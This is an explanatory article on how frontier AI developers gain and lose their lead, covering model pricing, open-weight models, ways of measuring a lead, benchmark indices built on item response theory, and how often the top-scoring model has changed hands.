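# How frontier AI developers lose their lead: capability, cost and the turnover of language models

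## Developers, model families and what it means to lead

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains language models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to answer questions, write software and work through long tasks unaided. Training one of the best models is very expensive, yet a rival usually matches it within weeks or months, and the price of the same capability falls many times over within a year. Investors want to know whether the spending can still pay off, and governments want to know how long a powerful capability stays limited to a few developers.

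### Who competes, and with what

At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) tracks these seven developers individually in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Other developers include Xiaomi and Meta, whose recent models were among those that Moonshot overtook in October, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

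Each developer sells a model family, which is a set of successive and differently sized models under one name. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) lists four Claude models on general sale in November: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A fifth, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards.

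Here, "frontier" means the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. Developers often have better models in house. For example, according to scaling01, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, or some version of it, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April.

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long, and they charge more for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. Prices vary widely within a family. Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends for bulk work such as sorting and extracting text, starts at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, eighty times Haiku's starting price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for "your hardest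 projects" and Sol for everyday work. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists Astra at $8 and $40 and Sol at $2 and $10, the same prices as Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also costs $2 and $10, so the companies presumably watch each other's prices.

Most of these models also have an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons in writing before it answers. Customers pay for that reasoning as output. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at the next level up and 88.71 cents at the maximum. On Sol, the smaller model, it cost 13.69 cents at maximum effort, more than on Astra at high effort. A single model name therefore covers several combinations of quality and cost, and a claim that one model beats another means little unless it specifies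 the effort settings.

The price per token is a poor guide to the bill for other reasons too. Anthropic's newer models cut text into smaller pieces, so the same passage counts as about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5.5 has the same rates as its predecessor but needs fewer tokens for the same work, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) puts the saving at up to 30% per task. In the most extreme case, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, although the two models have the same list price. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) adds that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. This is OpenAI's own comparison on a test it chose, but even if the true ratio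 were several times smaller, the list prices would not reflect it.

### Training, inference and open weights

These prices reflect two costs. Training cost is what a developer spends, mostly on computing, to produce a model. Inference cost is what it takes to run the model each time somebody uses it. Training cost stays the same however many people use the model, while inference cost grows with every answer. To recover its training cost, a developer has to charge more than the cost of inference, which it can do only while customers have no equally good model to switch to. A longer lead therefore gives it more time to recover what it spent on training.

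The strongest pressure on that margin comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these weights, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host. A company that downloads an open-weight model has to recover only the cost of running it (inference), not the cost of training it.

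No home computer can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though its weights are open (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. The model uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. When the largest models have open weights, any firm with a rack of suitable chips can sell access to them in competition with their makers. Closed models have far fewer providers, and the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive ones.

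### Four ways to be ahead

Models are compared using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Benchmarks quickly become less useful as scores rise, because a test on which every model scores near 100% can't distinguish between them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work, Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%. Different benchmarks can also rank the same model differently. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on its Intelligence Index. Two weeks later, the model ranked thirteenth on Agent Arena, which infers quality from how real users' sessions go. Analysts therefore often use a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI.

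Even on a single agreed index, "ahead" has at least four meanings. The simplest is the points gap, the difference between two models' scores on the same day. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. It is hard to say whether that is a large gap, because index points have no natural size. Epoch AI helps readers interpret its own index by noting that 8 points is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

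A lag in time is easier to grasp than a gap in points. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. To measure it, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model equalled or beat it. For Kimi's score of 337, that model was Claude Fable 5.1, which gives a lag of 93 days. The lag and the points gap change differently from day to day. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the points gap widened immediately. The lag grew by one day, as it did on each of the other days that month, because Kimi's score stayed the same and another day had passed since Fable 5.1's release.

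The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. It is a forecast, whereas the backward-looking lag is measured from past results. If the frontier rises by *p* points a month, the follower rises by *q*, and the gap is *g* points, the backward-looking lag is *g*/*p* months and the forward-looking lag is *g*/*q* months. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

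A sudden jump in the leader's score also makes the two measures of lag diverge. It immediately increases the forward-looking lag but doesn't change the backward-looking one, because the follower is still far below the new score. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to Epoch's scores and estimated that the Chinese frontier was about 6 months behind by the backward-looking measure. By the forward-looking measure, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, with a plausible range of roughly 9 to 14 months. They would still be behind at that point, because the frontier will have advanced by then.

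Finally, a developer can be ahead by offering equal quality for less. The measure of this lead is the price of a fixed capability, meaning the lowest price at which any available model reaches a set score. In September 2026, Anthropic undercut its own Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, by releasing Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 just three weeks after it. Opus 5.5 performed at Fable 5.1's level "on most work", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Outside scores from Artificial Analysis are consistent with that claim, at 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a month later with a score of 55, at half the price of Opus 5.5.

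An invented example shows how one developer can lead on some of the four and another on the rest. Two developers, Alder and Birch, are scored on the same index. Alder reached 150 points on 1 March and 160 on 1 September. Birch released its first 150-point model on 1 September, and its scores have been rising by 2.5 points a month. A job that needs a model of at least 150 points costs $3 on Alder's cheapest suitable model and $1 on Birch's.

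| Measure on 1 September | Result | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Points gap | 160 against 150 | Alder, by 10 points |
| Backward-looking lag | Alder reached 150 on 1 March | Alder, by 6 months |
| Forward-looking lag | Birch needs 10 points at 2.5 a month | Alder, by 4 months |
| Price at 150 points | $1 against $3 | Birch, at a third of the price |

A customer with that job is better off buying from Birch and gains nothing from Alder's lead, but one whose work needs 160 points can buy only from Alder, at whatever price Alder sets. Depending on the measure, Birch is six months behind, four months behind or the market leader.

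### Where the question came from

The argument over whether any of these leads can last dates from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In early April, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated a document inside the company. An anonymous person shared it on a public Discord server, and on 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). "Moat" is Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out (Fortune, 2023).

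Sernau claimed that both companies were losing to open source. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sernau wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He argued that Google had "no secret sauce", that its researchers kept leaving for competitors, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

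The evidence for "about as good" was thin. Some of it came from Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley. Users preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of comparisons, but that figure counts every tie in Koala's favour. Other evidence came from Vicuna, whose makers used GPT-4 to grade it, a method that Sernau called suspect. Patel and Ahmad said when they published the memo that they disagreed with it, and later benchmark results support them on the timing. In 2026, SemiAnalysis scored the models of that period on four benchmarks, with the best result of the era set to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2, the successor to the leaked model, scored 39.9. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024, more than a year after the memo.

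Anthropic was telling investors nearly the opposite in the same weeks. TechCrunch obtained its fundraising deck, and the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* describes a planned model ten times more capable than the best then available, costing a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic predicted in the deck that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. On this view, scale would protect the leaders because each generation would cost more than the last and fewer companies could afford the next one. VentureBeat linked the plan to concern at the time about "industrial capture", the concentration of AI's resources in a few firms.

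The two forecasts could both come true. Sernau was mostly talking about price, and about free models good enough for what most people do. Anthropic was talking about the forward-looking lag, which it expected to grow until measuring it no longer made sense. One developer could extend its lead in capability while free models take over the work that its previous generation of models used to do.

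## How different models are placed on one scale

### Why a single test wears out

Measuring a gap of 31 points or a lag of 93 days requires both models to be on the same scale. A single benchmark can provide that scale, but not for long, because the best scores soon approach the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, was the usual benchmark for about four years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% at the end of 2024, above the estimated level of human experts. Scores have risen faster on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real open-source software. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) gives the best score as 49% in October 2024 and 97% in July 2026.

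A test can't rank models if it is too easy or too hard for them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test can only rank models that score somewhere in the middle, since a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. For example, GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

Testers therefore keep moving to harder tests, so old and new models have scores on different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing, even though the dataset excludes models with three scores or fewer.

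### Item response theory

Exam boards faced this problem long before AI developers did. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has new questions every year, yet the blogger datamager points out that a score from 2015 is comparable with one from 2025. Item response theory makes this possible by placing test-takers and questions on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends on how far the test-taker's ability is above or below the question's difficulty.

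The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the theory to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) equal to 0.5. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher.

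The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

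A model's capability score has to rise by about 35 points to take it from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues relate this slope to how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of the others, so scores rise quickly as capability improves. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but models soon score too high for it to tell them apart.

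Epoch can't observe C, D or α directly, so it looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. This links models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, and a new model scores 50% on the hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Because σ(2) is about 0.88, the third model is 20 points above the easy test and 20 points below the hard one, which puts the two tests 40 points apart. A score of 50% means a model is level with the test, so the new model is 40 points ahead of the old one.

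Real scores never fit together exactly, so the fitting has to allow for error. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which picks the values that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values instead of a single best set. This method draws thousands of complete sets of C, D and α, and sets that fit the observed scores well turn up more often. A model's ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch doesn't include release dates, developers or computing power in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

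The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between them. These two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured in human working time by the research organisation METR.

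The intervals are often wide compared with the gaps people argue about. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 (interval 153.9 to 158.2), while Claude Fable 5 had 160 (interval 158 to 165). Fable was very probably ahead, but the intervals allow anything from a tie to a lead of 11 points.

Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI estimates all model scores and test difficulties together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In September, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166, two points more than Fable 5.1. By November, Epoch's newsletter listed Astra at 169. Scores for newly released models and difficulty estimates for the newest tests deserve the most caution. Most models score near zero on the newest tests, which Ho and colleagues think makes these tests look harder than they are.

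### From points to odds

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models, uses a simpler version of the theory. It works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and all tasks have the same slope:

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

Here *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. Statisticians call this the Rasch model. If several models attempt the same tasks and every task has the same weight, *θ* depends only on how many tasks a model solves, so solving a hard task and missing an easy one gives the same *θ* as the reverse.

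Under this formula, a model's odds of success, which are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, equal *e* to the power (*θ* − *δ*). Dividing one model's odds by another's removes *δ*, so the better model's odds are larger by the same factor on every task. CAISI (2026) sets its scale so that 200 points triple the odds. A gap of *g* points therefore multiplies the odds by 3 to the power *g*/200.

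In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the frontier, CAISI gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power 2.3 is about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and those of GPT-5.5 are 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of 93%. The same factor looks very different on harder and easier tasks:

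| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

A customer would hardly notice the difference on the easy task, but the hard task nearly always fails with the other model and succeeds more than half the time with GPT-5.5.

These figures apply to single tasks, and scores on whole benchmarks differ by less. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, so the ratio of the odds was about 4.4 instead of 12.5. On FrontierScience, a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, the scores were 79% and 74%, and the ratio was 1.3. The ratio should shrink somewhat on whole benchmarks, because they include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail. But the difference between 4.4 and 1.3 suggests that GPT-5.5's advantage is much larger in some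 kinds of work than in others, which a single *θ* can't express.

Item response theory doesn't remove human judgement either. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and to each benchmark within a domain. A different choice of domains would have produced a different gap.

### Weighted averages and human votes

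The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis makes that judgement openly. It is a weighted average of scores on nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) set the current weights on 27 October, when it launched version 5:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
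| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A weighted average is easy to check and explain. A model that gains 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, gains 1.5 points on the index. But an index score keeps the same meaning only while the tests stay the same, and they don't. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, all nine tests joined the index in their present form in September or October 2026. The firm removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in September because models had saturated it. It also cut CritPt, a test of research-level physics, from 70 questions to 40 by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts.

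Each such change lowers scores without any model getting worse. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model 61 in early September, but under version 5 it scores 57. The top score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in that time. datamager, who noticed the fall, recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that one version change had shifted the published scores by 30% on average.

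New tests can also change the distance between two models. Under version 4.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Under version 5, Opus still scores 58 but Kimi scores 46, so the gap grew to 12 points within days. Two tests added in version 5 account for almost 7 of those points. Kimi trails Opus by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which adds 3.75 index points to the gap, and by 31 on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, which adds another 3.1. Version 5 may well be the better measure, since it relies more on tests whose answers developers can't see. But plotting both results on one chart would make it look as if Kimi had fallen further behind in October, when only the tests had changed.

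On the same day, the firm launched a separate Progress Index for comparing models over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate made by applying item response theory to the firm's evaluations. When every model does badly on a hard new test, the low scores raise the test's estimated difficulty and don't lower the models' estimated ability. Raschka chose the Progress Index for this reason. Kimi's 31-point gap on the Progress Index can't be compared with 12 points on the Intelligence Index or with points on Epoch's index.

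Indexes differ in whether a model's score can change after it is published. Epoch revises old scores as new evidence comes in. datamager's index freezes each model's score at publication and calibrates new tests against the frozen models. Fixed scores are convenient for charts, but a mistake in an early score remains and can distort later ones.

scaling01 objects to the Intelligence Index on other grounds. In July, agents and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight, and the average took no account of how difficult each test was or how well it separated the models. In scaling01's view it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Yet the two kinds of index agree quite well. The Intelligence Index can't go above 100, so its scores bunch together near the top. scaling01 undid this compression with the logit, the inverse of σ, and could then predict a model's ECI from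 its Intelligence Index score with 37% less error than a straight line gave. For Kimi K3 the prediction was 158.3, and the direct calculation gave 155.5.

Arena ratings need no right answers at all. On the Arena website, a user gives the same request to two unnamed models and votes for the better result. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts a large number of votes into ratings:

probability that A beats B = σ(*β*A − *β*B)

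The curve is the same as in item response theory, but an opponent's strength, *β*B, replaces the difficulty of a task. As before, two models that were never matched directly can be compared through opponents they share. Arena reports the strengths on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking for web development with 1,712 and Kimi K3 was second with 1,682. At that 30-point difference, voters should prefer Opus about 54% of the time, so a customer who chose Kimi would get the preferred page nearly as often.

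Tests based on votes don't run out of questions, because users keep bringing new ones. But votes record what people like at a glance, which matters much more for a web page than for a legal analysis. Epoch leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis includes one, from AA-Briefcase, by converting it to a percentage. AA-Briefcase simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and other language models judge the results using a checklist and paired comparisons. The firm subtracts 500 from the resulting rating and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 66%, and with a weight of 15% it contributes almost 10 points to Sonnet's total.

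The same model can rank quite differently on these scales. Just after its launch in July, Kimi K3 was first in Arena's web-development ranking and third on the Intelligence Index. But its preliminary ECI score was between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, two models that OpenAI had already replaced.

### Whether one number is enough

All these indices compress many abilities into one number. Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number is enough, though they acknowledge that this can't be strictly true. To test their capability estimates against data not used to produce them, they compared them with METR's measurements of how long a task each model can complete. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation between models in task length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The benchmarks evidently measure some common ability, and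 combining them measures it better than most of them do alone.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* reached a similar result with a different method. The American research institute fitted a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. It didn't label the questions, and two abilities emerged, general reasoning and safety. The six reasoning benchmarks therefore needed only one dimension. But the result depends on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 chose ten safety benchmarks and found a safety dimension, and a collection with many long software projects and office tasks might well produce other dimensions.

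Those are the areas where the leading models of 2026 differ most. Kaliaperumal found that no model was best at everything in July and August. Claude Opus 5 led in web development as judged by users, and GPT-5.6 Sol led in command-line work. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests changes to large codebases, compared with 64.6% for Sol.

How much this matters depends on the measure. Kaliaperumal took fourteen benchmarks on which OpenAI had published results for six models and set the best score on each to 100. Sol, the best single model, averaged 97.6. A customer who always picked the best model for each benchmark would have scored 100, only 2.4 points more, and would have needed only Sol and Fable 5. By this measure, a single ranking is almost enough for choosing a model. But OpenAI chose the benchmarks for its own launch, the six models did not include Opus 5 or Kimi K3,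 and a high average can hide a large deficit on one benchmark. Sol's score on SWE-bench Pro, which a software company would care about more than the average, is only 81% of Fable's.

The same pattern appears within Epoch's data. Ho and colleagues compared each model's scores with those the formula predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering,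 so Astra trailed by three points in the field where many customers use it, despite leading by two points overall.

The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have the same weakness. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested it on 206 professional tasks from chip design to law, and it again came first overall but did badly at software engineering. First place on Artificial Analysis's nine tests is split among six models. Opus 5.5 leads three tests, GPT-6 Astra leads two, and four others lead one each, including Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

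A model can lead on a single test without having a real speciality. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle games, where the previous record was 7.8%. But Kaliaperumal reports that Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were statistically tied on Witness, a set of similar puzzles that developers had not seen. Training on material close to a test can raise a model's score on that test but do little for its performance on related work.

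*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* rates models on 18 separate abilities instead of giving each a single number, and finds steady progress on every ability it could observe. Its questions stop at difficulty level 5, so its estimates are weakest for the best models, and it doesn't include tasks in which a model acts as an agent. The 18 ratings also don't show which model is ahead overall unless someone decides how much each ability counts.

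Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale from 4,605 scores and then removed the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed considerably. When Zhu used the scale to adjust prices for quality, the estimated rate at which prices fell changed by about two-thirds of its original value. Estimates of how many months the second-ranked model will take to reach the first also depend on these distances, so they can be wrong even when every model is ranked correctly.

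For models a generation apart, the gap in common ability is much larger than these differences, so any of the indices will rank them correctly. When two current rivals are two or three points apart, the choice of tasks can determine which ranks higher.

### Effort, budgets and agent software

A score also depends on how the tester ran the model, and the effort setting alone can matter more than the choice of developer. Under version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, a difference of 23 points. The gap between Opus and Google's best model is 8 points. At low effort, Opus scores one point below Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in the same family, run at maximum effort.

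How much the effort setting changes a model's score depends on the tests. Version 5 contains more long tasks than version 4.3, and the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort doubled from 10 points to 20. More effort doesn't always raise the score. On Frontier-Bench, a coding test, Opus 5 scored 44.4% at its second-highest setting and 43.3% at its highest. The Progress Index shows each model at its best-scoring setting, so a lead on it means that one model's best score is higher than another's, regardless of what either costs to run.

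Testers also limit how long a model may work. CAISI allows 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on its two longest tests, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. Artificial Analysis stops a model after 500 steps on AA-Briefcase and after 50 on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine work across business software. A tight limit penalises models that reach the right answer slowly. Some limits apply to how long a model's code runs, not to its reasoning. Until September, Artificial Analysis gave programs written for SciCode, a scientific programming test, 60 seconds to run and marked some correct but slow ones as failures. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and graded the programs again.

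For longer tasks, a model needs agent software, often called a harness or scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps track of what has happened. The same model can do better in one program than in another, so Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents rates each model together with the program it runs in. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 scored 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's software can also split a job between several copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.8% to 91.9%.

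Developers usually report results from a set-up that suits their model, and outside testers often get lower ones. OpenAI reported 85.1% for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, while Kaliaperumal arrived at 82.6% from Vals AI's independent results. Sonnet 5.5's score of 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, mentioned earlier, is higher than any result from Artificial Analysis, which tested Sonnet 5.5 among other models and recorded a top score of 67%, for Kimi. These gaps of about 3 points are as large as many of the leads developers announce.

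CAISI and Artificial Analysis run every model under the same conditions. This is fair in one sense, but it can understate the capability of a model trained to work with particular software, which many customers will also use. Epoch combines its own tests with outside results, where the agent software often differs from model to model. Its formula treats these differences as random noise and estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Random noise cancels out over many scores, but the bias from developers choosing favourable set-ups doesn't, because it always raises the score. Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias, but they help least with new models, for which most of the available results may come from the developer.

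## How often the top model changes

In July 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long each model had held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before a higher-scoring model came out. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, led the longest, at 352 days. OpenAI's o1 was second, at 98 days. The 17 models that had led since GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch counted models, and a developer that replaces its own best model hasn't lost its lead. The table lists the record-holders according to the scores Epoch used on 1 September 2026. The scores and the list had changed slightly since July, but the list again has 17 successors to GPT-4.

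| Top from | Model | Developer | ECI (90% interval) | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 (fixed) | 84 |
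| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 98 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 (fixed) | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 42 |
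| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | until September |

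Only nine of the 17 changes moved the record from one developer to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another, sometimes by very little. GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5, beat GPT-5's record by 0.3 points.

The leading developer changed much less often than the leading model. Between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI held the record for all but 45 of 635 days. Google took it twice and kept it for about three weeks each time. A customer who bought only from OpenAI in those 21 months could nearly always have used the highest-scoring public model, but only by switching models every couple of months.

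### From Fable 5 to the tie in November

Anthropic retook the lead in June 2026 by so little that changes in Epoch's estimates later reversed the order twice, though neither model had changed. ProPakistani reported that month that Anthropic's Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. By the start of July, Epoch's estimates put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.29 to 161.00. In the September data, Fable 5 leads again, by 0.8 points.

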